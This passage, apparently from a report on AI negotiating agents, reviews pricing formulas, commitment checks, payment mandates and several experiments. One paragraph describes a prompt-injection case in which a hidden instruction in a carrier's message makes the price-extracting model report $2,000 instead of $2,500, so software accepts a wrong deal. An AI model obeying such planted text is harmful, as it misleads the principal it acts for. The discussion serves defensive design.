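| Matching the carrier's concessions | 66.5% | 0.695 | 0 | 0.462 |
| Anchor-and-resume | 65.1% | 0.690 | 0 | 0.449 |

Anchor-and-resume never lowered an offer, which is consistent with the proof, but it saved the least per attempt, about 5 percent less than the straight line. Adjusting *β* to the spread did not help either. The quick rule did better on narrow loads, and the patient rule did better on wide ones. Nguyen and colleagues claim that their method had the highest agreement rate on narrow loads, at 68.4 percent. That seems to be a mistake, since the quick rule reached 72.3 percent overall and its results barely varied with the spread.

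The comparison may be unfair to the method, because none of the scripted carriers broke off talks when the broker lowered an offer. If real carriers do, a rule that never lowers an offer should do better relative to the others. But the rule also has a drawback. In 3.2 percent of negotiations, the target fell below the broker's last offer and the broker had to hold its price, and only 29.7 percent of those negotiations ended in a deal.

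The more relevant comparison is with a language model that set its own prices. Nguyen and colleagues gave gpt-oss-20b the same loads and told it to start low, concede gradually and never exceed the maximum. It reached agreement in 69.6 percent of negotiations, compared with 64.4 percent for anchor-and-resume, a difference that could be due to chance. Its savings per agreement were lower, at 0.642 versus 0.690. Savings per attempt were almost equal, at about 0.45 for the model and 0.44 for anchor-and-resume.

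The model reached a deal with 32.9 percent of the carriers that barely moved on price, compared with 4.4 percent for the formula. But it also lowered its own offer 2.64 times per negotiation on average. Its prompt did not forbid this, so a better prompt would probably have reduced the number.

These results support a modest case for software. The formula earned about as much as the model, used almost no computing power, and made predictable offers. The model was small, and a leading model might do better.

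In a final test, language models played the carriers. The formula closed 75.8 percent of these negotiations, with savings of 0.707, mainly because the models conceded more readily than the scripted carriers. Carriers instructed to barely concede made a deal 52.9 percent of the time.

### Misreadings and wrong numbers

A working system has to extract the counterpart's price from ordinary prose, and a language model could still do damage at that step. The freight tests left that step out; their rule-driven broker had no language model and sent template messages to carriers that did.

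Suppose the buyer with *β* = 2 is about to offer $912, and the seller writes, "I could do 900 if you handle the shipping, otherwise 980." If the model passes on only the number 900, the software will accept, because $900 is less than $912. The buyer will then have agreed to pay for shipping without knowing it.

Simple parsers make cruder mistakes. The keyword rules that He and colleagues published count "Great, let me ask my boss" as agreement. Language models understand such a sentence better, but Bianchi, Chia and colleagues (2024) found in *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* that they too could misread an offer. In a game about dividing $100, GPT-3.5 held all the money and proposed to give Claude 2.1 $30 in return for $10. Claude 2.1 had no money to give, yet it called the trade fair and accepted. Both models are long out of date, and newer ones should make this mistake less often.

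A separate field for the offer, like the offer function in Bergemann's simulator, removes most of the problem. Bianchi and colleagues had agents put each proposed trade between fixed tags. Both methods work when the two sides use the same system, but a supplier who answers by email won't fill in fields or tags. In that case, the agent should repeat the full terms when it accepts ("We accept $900, with shipping included") and give the supplier a chance to object.

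Nguyen and colleagues argue that their design also resists prompt injection, because the pricing formula never processes the carrier's messages. This protects the formula, but if a model extracts the price from those messages, a hidden instruction could make it report $2,000 when the carrier wants $2,500, and the software would accept based on the wrong price.

Errors in the outgoing message are easier to prevent. *TERMS-Bench* uses a language model to write its simulated counterparts' messages. The prompt contains the decision, the price, and instructions to repeat the exact figure and add no new information, but no prompt can guarantee that the model will comply. The placeholder that He and colleagues used is safer because software inserts the number after choosing the sentence. Before sending a message, a program can also compare every figure in it with the computed price.

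Promises about other terms are harder to catch, since a sentence like "we'll collect it on Friday" contains no price. Even a library of sentences written by people has this problem. He et al. encouraged the people who supplied their sentences to bargain over extras such as free delivery, so an agent that reused one with the right price could also concede something the principal never approved.

### A formula that the other side can learn

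A seller who knows the rule in the machine example has no reason to accept $808. The buyer will offer $1,000 in round 10 whatever *β* is, so the seller can refuse every earlier offer and take the whole $200 surplus.

The usual defence is to stop short of the real limit, as the freight broker does by conceding only to its target. If the machine buyer's software stopped at $900, a seller who waited would get $900, but the buyer would miss every deal with sellers whose minimum is between $900 and $1,000.

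The freight results give some idea of how much a carrier gains by waiting. Anchor-and-resume kept 0.813 of the gap against cooperative carriers and 0.666 against those that held out until late. The rule that matched the carrier's concessions kept even less against the late holdouts, 0.611, so reacting to the counterpart does not necessarily solve the problem. None of these carriers had learned the broker's formula, and a carrier that had would presumably do better.

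Real carriers deal with the same brokers repeatedly. Setting *β* from the spread may help them, because they can then infer something about a broker's margin from how fast it concedes early on. A carrier that knew the formula, *β* and the number of rounds would lack only the minimum and the target, and could estimate both from the first few offers. A broker could vary the deadline or *β* at random to hide them, but Nguyen and colleagues did not test this.

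A counterpart can also learn a language model's habits, as with the trained buyer that opened at $10 and ended at $30. But it can solve a published formula exactly.

### Deals with several terms

A formula that sets only the price can't offer a higher price in return for later payment. Nguyen and colleagues leave pickup times and payment terms to future work. Models that choose their own offers often miss such trades too, as the car sellers studied by Cosentino and colleagues did. It is therefore better to compare the formula with software that can value several terms at once.

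Kwon, Hae and colleagues (2025), in *ASTRA*, built such a system for a game in which two campers divide supplies that each values differently. The agent asks what the other camper wants most and estimates how many points each item is worth to them. A language model judges whether the partner is being generous or greedy and chooses two settings. A standard optimisation program, called a linear programming solver, then searches for the division that maximises

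*own points* + (1 − *λ*) × *partner's points*

without giving the agent more than a chosen maximum. With *λ* at 1, the solver considers only the agent's own points, and with *λ* at 0 it counts both sides equally. The model set *λ* at around 0.9 against greedy partners and 0.3 against generous ones. The solver repeats the search with nearby settings to produce several candidates, and the model picks one by judging how likely the partner is to accept it and how well it fits the agent's tactics. Software thus does the arithmetic, but the model keeps more influence over the offer than it has in OG-Narrator.

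Kwon and colleagues ran 100 simulated negotiations with the solver and 100 without it, against an ordinary partner:

| Agent | Own points per deal | Talks without a deal | Own points, all talks | Partner's points, all talks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the solver | 24.31 | 16% | 21.22 | 12.98 |
| Without the solver | 20.75 | 4% | 20.12 | 16.36 |

With the solver, the agent gained 3.56 more points per completed deal, but more talks failed, which erased most of that gain. Across all talks, the agent gained 1.10 points and its partner lost 3.38, leaving them worse off combined.

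Against partners instructed to be greedy, 85 percent of talks ended without a deal, and the agent averaged only 7.9 points. The agent walks away after three turns in a row without a concession, or when the partner twice offers less than its fallback despite a warning. Kwon and colleagues defend this as strategic, since a reputation for leaving may help in later negotiations, but they did not simulate any. Judging from the averages, walking away was worth 5 points. A partner who refuses to concede may still be offering more than that, so a company using such a system should compare the current offer with its fallback before the software ends the talks.

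## The case for checking every commitment before it binds

People who favour commitment checks would leave the bargaining to the model, including prices. It could choose its opening offer, trade one term for another and change strategy partway through, as long as ordinary software checked all offers and acceptances before they could bind the principal.

Liang and Xu reach a similar view from their audit. They call automated profit verification a necessary guardrail for the weakest class of models and expect stronger models to need only lighter monitoring. They did not test such a check. But comparing two numbers takes almost no computation, so even a company whose agent makes a loss in one deal out of 480 would save little by leaving the check out.

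### From draft to sent message

Suppose the buyer of the used machine keeps these limits in its purchasing system: one machine, a total of at most $1,000, delivery by Friday, payment at least 30 days later, and a supplier from the approved list. The agent drafts the reply, "We can offer $950, and we'll pay the $80 for delivery."

The software first needs the terms in a form it can read without interpreting prose. *TERMS-Bench* makes its agents answer with a record that has separate fields for the decision (offer, accept or reject), the price and the message to the counterpart. A real purchase also needs fields for the quantity, the delivery charge, the payment date and any warranty.

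The message and the fields then have to agree. If the agent has entered a price of $950 and a delivery charge of zero but its draft mentions 80, a program that compares the figures will return the draft because no field contains 80. The program would miss "we'll take care of delivery", which contains no figure, so it is safer to have software write the whole sentence that states the terms and leave the friendly part to the model. A second language model can also look for promises that are missing from the fields. It will sometimes overlook a promise, so the company should let it stop a message but never approve one.

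The next step is to check the limits. With the delivery charge entered correctly, the total is $1,030, which is $30 over the limit. This step also checks the quantity, the dates and whether the agent may buy this kind of goods from this supplier.

For goods the company will resell, the software also has to compute the profit. A formula that ignored unsold stock would always approve the loss-making $4,700 supply contract described earlier. But a company can correct a formula once, while a model has to get the calculation right in every negotiation.

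The software then sends any message that passes the check. If a field is missing or contradictory, it returns the message to the agent for repair. If the message breaks a limit, the software refuses it and the agent goes on bargaining. If the rules allow a deal but the company wants someone to see it, the software refers it to a person. When the company has left its real limit out of the prompt, the refusal should not mention the figure, because the agent might repeat it to the seller.

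All this works only if the agent has no other way to reach the seller. An agent with its own email account could agree to $1,050 by email. The message also shouldn't change after the check. *Constitutional Gating and Deterministic Recovery for Multi-Agent LLM Negotiation* (Nakatsu and Wang, 2026) describes a sales system whose software checked messages and then shortened them to a maximum length, cutting the end off 19 of 95. In a negotiation, this could remove a condition such as "provided you pay for shipping".

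### Why acceptance needs its own check

A test that looks for a price above $1,000 in an agent's message can catch an offer that states one. It will miss a one-word acceptance such as "Deal!", because the terms being accepted are in someone else's message.

In one transcript from *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, an agent proposed a new split of the goods and added the word ACCEPT to its own proposal. A program that searched only for that word might have closed the deal on the counterpart's previous terms, which the agent had just tried to change.

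The message format in that study therefore requires every acceptance to name the offer it accepts. Software can look up that offer, confirm that the counterpart made it and has not since replaced it, and apply the limits to the recorded terms. The check then doesn't depend on the agent recalling the offer correctly. If the seller asked for $950 plus $80 for delivery, the software tests $1,030 against the limits, even if the agent has calculated a different total.

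An outgoing offer can also bind the principal, as soon as the other side accepts. Suppose the company needs one machine and the agent has offered $900 to each of three sellers. Each offer is within a $1,000 limit, but if all three sellers accept, the company has bought three machines for $2,700. The software has to count open offers against the budget or allow only one at a time.

### The used machine again

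The table shows the results of running three deals from the earlier example through a check on each side. The buyer's limit is still $1,000 and the seller's is $800. The warranty case has two rows because the result depends on where the seller's agent put the promise.

| Deal | Buyer's check | Seller's check |
|---|---|---|
| $1,050 | Refuses, $50 over the limit | Passes |
| $990 | Passes | Passes |
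| $950, warranty promised only in the message | Refuses if the buyer's stored terms require a warranty, otherwise passes | Passes unless it also tests the text |
| $950, warranty entered as a term of the offer | Passes | Refuses, because the product record shows no warranty |

The $1,050 deal is the easy case. Refusing it saves the buyer $50, and the agents can keep negotiating toward a price that suits both sides.

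At $990, there is nothing for the software to refuse, and a lower stored limit would cost the buyer some good deals.

Only the seller's records can show that the warranty does not exist. A buyer without access to them can insist that any promise it cares about appear as a term of the offer. If the seller's agent then enters the false warranty as a term, the buyer's check will pass it. If the seller runs no check of its own, the deal will go through, but the buyer will have the promise in writing.

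### An experiment at Oxford

*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* comes closest to a controlled test of software that inspects each message. Wael Albayaydh and Rui Zhao of the University of Oxford started from Agent2Agent, a standard for messages between agents that Google announced in April 2025. The standard specifies how messages travel but not what makes an offer sensible. They wrote rules for this, called invariants, and designed a program that sits between the two agents and enforces them.

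Under the bargaining rules, each offer must carry the next turn number, and nobody can move the deadline once talks have begun. The shares of each good that the two sides claim in their latest proposals must not add up to more than the whole. An agent may not worsen its own position twice in a row without giving a reason. The program sends back any message that breaks a firm rule, forwards merely suspicious messages with a note attached, and logs everything.

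None of these rules contains a principal's price limit, so the experiment can test whether a check makes talks more orderly, but not whether it prevents losses. The rule about shares, read literally, would also block most counteroffers, because two sides that disagree normally claim more than 100 percent between them. If each side wants 60 percent of a good, for example, the claims add up to 120 percent.

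In the main task, two agents divided 100 units of good A and 100 units of good B. One agent valued A at 2 points per unit and B at 1, and the other had the opposite values. The best deal gives each agent all of its preferred good, for 400 points in total. Splitting both goods evenly looks fair but yields only 300 points, or 75 percent of the maximum.

Albayaydh and Zhao ran 30 trials in each of three conditions: free conversation, a required message format, and that format with the checking program. They used two of Meta's Llama models, and both agents in a trial ran on the same one. The value and spread (standard deviation) below cover only trials that ended in a deal.

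| Model | Condition | Deals | Value achieved | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Free conversation | 90.0% (about 97% after the audit) | 75.3% | 10.2 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Format only | 100% | 75.8% | 15.2 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Format and check | 100% | 78.2% | 8.3 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | Free conversation | 93.3% | 76.1% | 9.3 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | Format only | 100% | 83.5% | 6.6 points |
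| Llama 4 Scout | Format and check | 100% | 82.8% | 5.8 points |

Albayaydh and Zhao did the audit because a program had identified agreements in free conversation by searching for keywords. An early version of the program put the smaller model's success rate at only 70 percent. A better version raised it to 90 percent, and they read the three remaining failures themselves. In two of them the agents had plainly agreed, but one pair never used the word ACCEPT and the other put it on the same line as the numbers, where the program did not search. The third was the case of the agent that accepted its own proposal. The true rate was therefore about 29 out of 30.

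### What thirty trials can support

After the audit, the smaller model's success rates in free conversation and in the structured conditions differ by a single trial. The larger model failed twice in free conversation and never with the format, which could also be chance. The abstract's claim that structure "pushed" success to 100 percent thus rests on very few failures. Thirty successes in a row don't establish a 100 percent success rate either, because a system that fails 9.5 percent of the time would still complete 30 trials without a failure about one time in twenty.

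With Llama 4 Scout, the format raised the value of the deals by 7 points, more than chance would easily explain. Adding the check barely changed the average value for either model. In free conversation, both models did about as well as they would have with an even split.

Albayaydh and Zhao regard the smaller spread as their most robust result because it appeared with both models. With Llama 3.1 8B, the spread fell by almost half, and by a standard statistical test, chance alone would produce so large a difference well under 1 percent of the time. But a few very poor deals in the unchecked condition could account for much of that difference. With Llama 4 Scout, chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one observed about half the time. The results also don't include how often the program intervened, so we can't tell whether it removed errors or whether the rule about shares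 just pushed the offers closer together.

The two models differed much more clearly in a second task. Three agents bid for an item worth 40, 65 and 90 to them, and the highest bidder won but paid the second-highest bid. The best strategy in such an auction is to bid exactly what the item is worth to you, because your bid decides whether you win but not what you pay. The agent with the value of 90 won all 30 auctions with each model. Llama 4 Scout bid exactly 90 every time, while Llama 3.1 8B did so once and otherwise bid anywhere from 75 to 100.

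Thirty trials are enough to distinguish 30 from 1, but they show how each model behaves in this one auction and are weak evidence of its honesty in general. They also support Albayaydh and Zhao's practical point that anyone who looked only at who won would have rated the two models as equally good. The bids above 90 did no harm here because the nearest rival valued the item at 65, but against a rival who bid 95, a bid of 100 would have lost money. A commitment check that compared the bid with the stored value would have refused it, but the checking program running in the experiment had no such rule.

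In the third task, three agents, each with its own private costs, had to agree on exactly the same division of five jobs within six rounds. Albayaydh and Zhao completed 24 trials before they used up their daily allowance of model calls. Only one trial ended in agreement, and that deal achieved just 52.2 percent of the possible value. They had kept no transcripts, and found afterwards that their code gave the agents the same instructions in every condition. They suspect that the task was too hard for the small model. Whatever the cause, a strict message format does not guarantee agreement when three parties have to coordinate.

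### Ending talks that go nowhere

A negotiation can stall even when every message passes its check, so ending it requires a separate stop rule. The simplest is a limit on the number of rounds. Another ends the talks when neither side has changed its offer for, say, three rounds, and a third limits what the company spends on model calls.

When a stop rule applies, the software still has to accept or reject the counterpart's last offer. Suppose the seller of the machine has repeated a price of $940 three times while the agent keeps asking for less. The buyer gains nothing if the software leaves, but gains $60 if it accepts any final price within the limit.

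Nakatsu and Wang, of the company AO, tested stop rules and recovery on a team of sales agents running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The agents wrote to a simulated investment executive to ask for a meeting. The simulation used fixed text patterns to determine whether the executive agreed, and used another model only to write the replies. In some scenarios the executive demanded that the agents follow a link to a confidentiality agreement, which their rules forbade, so the talks could not progress. A program detected this deadlock whenever the executive's reply contained the link and the agents had not repeated it.

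None of the five runs without a recovery step led to a meeting. In another five, the software deleted the agents' record of the conversation and sent a fixed message, and all five led to a meeting. This comparison proves little, because the runs without recovery ended as soon as the program detected a deadlock, so the agents had no chance to resolve it. Nakatsu and Wang also acknowledge that they wrote the fixed message to match the executive's acceptance rule.

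Another five runs give better evidence about who should do the checking. In each run, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the recovery message and reviewed it in a separate call, and a coded rule also checked it. The model approved four of the five drafts, while the coded rule rejected all five. Nakatsu and Wang had left one of the required elements out of the writing instructions, and the coded rule was stricter than the executive's own, so the rejected drafts might have worked. Even so, a model reviewer can approve a fluent message that lacks a required element.

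The system required every message to contain a question, which is very simple to test. The coded check found 11 messages without a question mark, and the model fixed each one at the first attempt. In the simpler scenario, where the executive kept turning down polite pitches, a loop detector ended every unsuccessful run after four turns. The experiment had only five runs in each condition and a single sales task, so it illustrates how stop rules limit the length of failed talks, but not how often real negotiations would need them.

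### Valid deals in a simulated trade war

In *TradeWar* (Kong, Yang and Hou, 2026), agents negotiate tariffs and shares of trade for six imaginary countries. Before an agreement takes effect, the simulator converts it into a fixed form that lists the parties, product, direction of trade, type of term, size and duration. It rejects anything it cannot parse or that lies outside the possible range, so an agreement that promises only "better market access" has no effect.

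Kong and colleagues' agent, TACTIC, runs an additional check before it signs a deal. The check confirms that the trade route exists, the importer and exporter are the right way round, the simulator supports the type of term, the numbers are in range, and the deal fits the agent's current plan. They state that the check does not decide whether to accept a weak but feasible deal.

Buyers can also receive less than promised after signing a feasible deal. An exporter might promise 50 units each to three countries when it can produce only 100. If all three have equal priority, each receives about 33. A buyer's commitment check could catch some of these cases by comparing the promised quantity with the supplier's capacity, if the buyer knows it.

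All the language-model agents ran on GPT-4o-mini. An agent with only a prompt reached agreement in 75 percent of cases and had an economic score of 57.1 out of 100, while TACTIC reached agreement in 85 percent and scored 68.8. The gap was much wider on trade targets, of which the prompted agent met 43.6 percent and TACTIC met 71.3 percent. The simulator rejected invalid terms from both, so validity alone does not produce good deals. Kong and colleagues did not test TACTIC without its check, so its gains may come entirely from its other parts, such as its memory of how earlier deals turned out.

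### Spending limits outside the agent

A buyer's commitment check normally runs on the buyer's own system. Payment companies are building a version that runs at the point of payment, where neither the agent nor its developer can switch it off. The best documented version is the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025 and has since donated to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops authentication standards. *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* lists hallucinated product details and misread requests among the errors AP2 is meant to guard against. One of its examples is a user who wants two concert tickets near the stage for no more than $1,000 but won't be available when they go on sale.

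The user's instructions become a mandate, a digital document with a cryptographic signature that reveals any later change. The agent drafts an open mandate that states the user's conditions, and the user approves it on a screen that no language model may control. When the agent finds suitable tickets, the merchant signs the exact order, and the agent then signs a closed mandate that ties the payment to that order. Before payment, the merchant checks the order against the user's conditions, and the provider of the payment credentials (a digital wallet, for example) checks the amount. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires both to use deterministic code for these checks, even if a language model handles the rest of their work.

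AP2's *Payment Mandate* lists the conditions that can be set on a payment, including a range for the amount, a total budget over several payments, a list of permitted merchants, and earliest and latest dates. If the buyer of the machine had signed a mandate with a maximum of $1,000, an agent that agreed to $1,050 would have received an error message instead of a payment credential. The protocol also partly addresses the problem of several open offers, because an agent may not present an open mandate again until it has received a rejection for the previous attempt.

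The stored figure still has to be right. The amount range is supposed to be in cents, but the example beside the definition gives a maximum of 100.50, which looks like dollars. If one company stored a limit of $1,000 as 100,000 cents and another's software read it as dollars, the agent could spend up to $100,000.

Mastercard has a similar product for businesses, Agent Pay for Machines, introduced in June 2026. The Paypers' *Mastercard, Antom test AI agent payments* reports that it lets a company set permitted purchases and spending limits and enforces them when the agent pays. In a pilot in Singapore, an agent used it to buy digital services. The report gives no figures on how many bad payments the limits stopped. Many shopping agents rely on simpler measures. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* lists purchase size limits, alerts, confirmation prompts and logs of what the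 agent did and why.

### What a payment mandate leaves uncovered

None of AP2's listed conditions tests whether a price is good, so a mandate with a $1,000 limit allows the purchase at $990. AP2 also does not specify how the agent works out what the user wants. If the agent misunderstands and drafts a limit of $2,000, the user has to notice the mistake before signing.

Another gap is that the merchant's signature covers the order but not promises made in the conversation, such as an invented warranty that appears only in the chat. Merchants also worry about what agents say. Lee Campbell, who leads work on identity and authentication for Android at Google, says it is a challenge for them to ensure that the agent "accurately represents what you offer", according to Biometric Update's *Anthropic pushes Claude deeper into agentic commerce as identity standards evolve*.

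Proving that an agent is genuine does not establish what it is allowed to buy. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports that iProov, an identity company, is concerned about agents that log in with a valid credential when nobody has verified the specific purchase. AP2's signed conditions address this, but only where the user, merchant and payment provider all support them, and the industry has not yet agreed on common standards.

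The payment conditions protect the buyer. A seller's agent that agrees to a price below cost breaks no condition in the buyer's mandate, so the seller has to run its own check before signing the order. AP2 also doesn't cover a shopping agent passing its mandate to another agent, such as a specialist negotiator.

The timing of a check matters most in company purchasing. A shopper usually pays when the deal closes, so refusing the payment can stop the deal. A company may agree to a supply contract in March and pay the invoice in May. If its agent agreed to $1,050, above its payment limit, the limit would block the transfer two months after the supplier started work, and the company might still owe the money. The company needs to check the commitment at the moment of acceptance, even if the payment system adds protection later.

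## Losses that break no rule

A commitment check stops deals the principal has ruled out, but an agent can also lose money on deals the principal allows. Suppose a company buys 1,000 used machines through its agent. As in the earlier example, every seller would accept $800 per machine and the company would pay up to $1,000. The table compares five possible agents against an even split at $900.

| Prices paid | Violations | Buyer's total gain | Shortfall |
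|---|---|---|---|
| $900 every time | 0 | $100,000 | $0 |
| $900, but $1,050 in 20 deals | 20 | $97,000 | $3,000 |
| $900, but $1,050 in 120 deals | 120 | $82,000 | $18,000 |
| $930 every time | 0 | $70,000 | $30,000 |
| $990 every time | 0 | $10,000 | $90,000 |

The agent that always pays $990 passes every check and gives up 95 percent of the surplus. An agent would have to pay $1,050 in 600 of the 1,000 deals to cost the company as much. Making 120 such violations in 1,000 deals, roughly the rate of the worst buyer in the consumer experiment, would cost less than overpaying by $30 in every deal.

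The result depends on the size of the violations, though. A poor deal within the limits can cost the buyer at most the $200 surplus, but the loss on a deal above the limit has no maximum. If an agent confused dollars with cents and paid $100,000 for one machine, that purchase would wipe out nearly all the gain from the other 999, and this risk alone is a good reason to have a check.

An even split is also only a benchmark, since the buyer isn't entitled to half the surplus. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), a study of honesty in bargaining agents, points out that the price only divides the surplus. The $90 that the buyer gives up at $990, compared with an even split, therefore goes to the seller.

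How much this matters in practice depends on whether real agents settle nearer to $900 or to $990.

### House sales at the edge of the range

*LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compared language models negotiating the sale of a house with human results from an earlier experiment. The seller asks for $240,000 but will accept $225,000, and the buyer will pay up to $235,000, so the midpoint of the range both would accept is $230,000. Four small OpenAI models each played both sides, in 100 negotiations per model. In one format the two sides wrote free text, and in the other they exchanged only numbers.

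The researchers wanted to describe how each side conceded. The concession rule shown earlier bends in only one direction, so it can't describe a negotiator who holds firm, gives ground quickly and then holds firm again. They used an S-shaped curve instead:

offer(*x*) = *d* + *b* × tanh(*a* × *x* − *c*)

Here *x* is the turn, and the function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, so the offers rise from *d* − *b* to *d* + *b*. The value of *a* sets how fast they rise, and *c* sets when. With *d* = $229,000, *b* = $4,000, *a* = 1 and *c* = 3, a buyer's first five offers are about $225,100, $226,000, $229,000, $232,000 and $232,900.

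Shah and colleagues then computed a rigidity index, 1 − 1.32 / (|*a*| × *T*), where *T* is the number of turns. The fraction is the share of the negotiation between the curve's two sharpest bends, where the offers move fastest. The buyer above scores 0.74 over five turns, and a buyer who concedes steadily scores close to zero. Human buyers scored 0.64 in free text, while GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.008 as a buyer.

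These scores deserve little weight. The talks lasted only five or six turns on average, so the researchers were fitting four adjustable numbers to a handful of offers. The final prices are better evidence because they need no curve:

| Bargainers | Median price, free text | Seller's share at that price | Median price, numbers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | $230,000 | 50% | $230,000 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | $228,500 | 35% | $228,000 |
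| o4-mini | $226,300 | 13% | $226,000 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | $225,000 | 0% | $225,000 |
| GPT-4o-mini | $225,000 | 0% | $225,000 |

Every median price is within both sides' limits, but with two of the models, the typical sale was at the lowest price the seller could accept, which left the seller no gain.

The researchers also varied each side's bargaining position. Some prompts described a strong seller, with many interested buyers and no hurry, and others a desperate one, who had to sell the house in a recession. The strong seller should get more. With GPT-4.1-mini, both sellers got a median of $232,500, and with GPT-4.1-nano, both got $235,000. With o4-mini, the strong seller got $226,300 and the desperate one $235,000.

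Those prompts included a description of the house and recent sales nearby. Without this information, GPT-4.1-mini and o4-mini settled at $225,000 in all six scenarios tested. So details about fireplaces and local prices affected the split more than the seller's need for money did.

The prompts may explain part of the pattern. The buyer prompts that Shah and colleagues print set a target of $225,000, which is also the seller's minimum. A buyer that opened at that price and stayed there was following its instructions, so its behaviour is poor evidence that it failed to read the seller. The prompts explain less of the sellers' behaviour, because the sellers started with an asking price of $240,000 and conceded all the way to their minimum.

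Shah and colleagues also conclude that bargaining ability does not improve with better models, but they can't establish that by testing four small models from one company, each negotiating with itself.

### What newer models keep

Later experiments with stronger models give mixed results. GPT-5 did about as well as the business students it negotiated against. In Liang and Xu's audit, the split depended more on which company made the model than on how capable it was.

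Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench* found the worst outcomes. In its marketplace task, a buyer's agent negotiates over one product with a seller that runs on Gemini 3 Flash and always opens above the buyer's reservation price. As the buyer's agent, GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash closed nearly every deal but kept almost none of the surplus.

The researchers also compared each agent's moves with those of a simple program that gathers information, opens with a favourable offer and concedes only when better options have run out. By this standard, GPT-4.1 was careless and got a poor deal in 95 percent of its negotiations. The other three models were diligent and still got poor deals in about 90 percent of theirs. But Microsoft scores deals above the reservation price as zero, the same as deals exactly at it, so some of these results may be limit violations that a commitment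 check would have stopped.

In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026), also at Microsoft, adapted the same task and got very different results. The buyer's average share was 0.804 with GPT-4.1, 0.727 with GPT-5.2 and 0.985 with GPT-5.5. They also trained a small, 4-billion-parameter open model, first on example negotiations and then by reinforcement learning with the buyer's share as the reward. Its share rose from 0.174 to 0.838.

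GPT-4.1 thus kept almost nothing in one version of the task and four-fifths of the surplus in the other. Most of that difference must come from the set-up, so GPT-5.5's high score isn't evidence that newer models have solved the problem. A company can't assume that an agent will win the same share in one market as it did in another.

Sellers can be too accommodating as well. When Liu and colleagues had general-purpose models sell to several buyers at once, the models that closed more deals usually kept less of the surplus. GPT-5.1 with high reasoning reached a deal in 68.0 percent of cases, a good rate for an untrained model, but its score for the seller's share was only 0.181.

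### Four markets in one office

*Project Deal*, which Anthropic ran in December 2025 and published in April 2026, tested whether differences like these persist when people trade their own belongings. Each of the 69 employees who took part got $100 to spend. Before trading began, Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Their answers went into the agent's prompt.

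The agents then traded in four markets at the same time. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. Only one market, an all-Opus one, was real, and participants handed over the goods they had agreed to trade in its 186 deals. They learned which market was real, and how the four differed, only after filling in a survey.

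The same people and possessions appeared in every market, so Anthropic could estimate how much users gained from having the stronger model. The p-value in the last column is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the choice of model had no effect.

| Outcome | Opus compared with Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sells | 6.6 points higher | 0.057 |
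| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal (1 to 7) | 0.22 higher | 0.378 |

The average item sold for $20.05, so the better model was worth about 12 or 13 percent of the price to either side. The gap on a single item could be much larger. In one market, an Opus agent asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby, and several buyers bid the price up to $65. In another, a Haiku agent asked $40 for it and sold it for $35. If the owner's minimum was $30, a commitment check would have approved both sales.

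The price estimates cover all 782 deals completed across the four markets, and those deals were not completed purely by chance. If Opus agents were also better at finding good opportunities, the estimates overstate their skill at haggling. Anthropic also reports that Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers, but those averages cover different items, so the gap is a poor measure of skill.

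### Worse deals that felt fair

Participants rated fairness on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Deals made by Opus agents averaged 4.05, and those made by Haiku agents averaged 4.06. The survey also asked people to rank what they had bought and sold in each market. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 preferred the Haiku result, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

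Anthropic concludes that people with weaker agents did not notice their disadvantage. This is reasonable, but 28 people are too few to rule out a moderate preference for the Opus results. The packages also contained different items, so someone might sensibly prefer a book they wanted to a few extra dollars. Still, a bad price would be easy to miss, because the ruby's owner would see a sale at $35 and have no way of knowing that another agent could have got $65.

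The negotiating style people asked for made little difference. Some participants told Claude to be nice to their colleagues, and others told it to bargain hard and open low. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. Once Anthropic adjusted for this, the difference shrank to around $1 and was no longer statistically significant. Aggressive buyers paid 56 cents more on average, a difference consistent with no effect. Because participants chose their own instructions, this comparison was a weaker test than the one between randomly assigned models.

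The agents did follow instructions about style. One employee asked his agent to act like a down-on-his-luck cowboy, and it stayed in character throughout. When it advertised for a bicycle, it told the whole market that it had "up to $100" to spend. It later bought a broken folding bike for $65, down from an asking price of $75. The price was well within its budget, but in another market, a Haiku agent sold the same buyer the same bike for $38.

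Another agent bought its user a snowboard identical to one he already owned. The price may have been good, but a second snowboard was worth little to him. To prevent such purchases, a company would need software that checks them against its existing stock as well as a budget.

The participants were all volunteers from Anthropic, which makes the models, and they were trading small items with colleagues. Anthropic says it did not make the market especially competitive. A professional supplier has more reason to look for an agent's weaknesses, so a weak agent could lose more in ordinary business. This experiment can't show how much more.

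### Taking the first offer

An agent can also overpay because it stops looking too soon. Zhu and colleagues saw this when buyers with large budgets accepted the first price they could afford. The Microsoft study *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) found a similar habit in a market where buyers could choose among several sellers.

In one simulation, agents represent both the businesses and the customers, who are looking for restaurants or building contractors. A customer's agent searches for businesses, asks about prices and services, receives proposals and pays for one of them. The customer's gain is the value of the order minus its price. A meal that costs $11 on average is worth $22 to the customer, who gains $11 by buying it at that price. If the customer asked for live music and the restaurant has none, the meal counts as worthless and the customer loses the $11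 paid.

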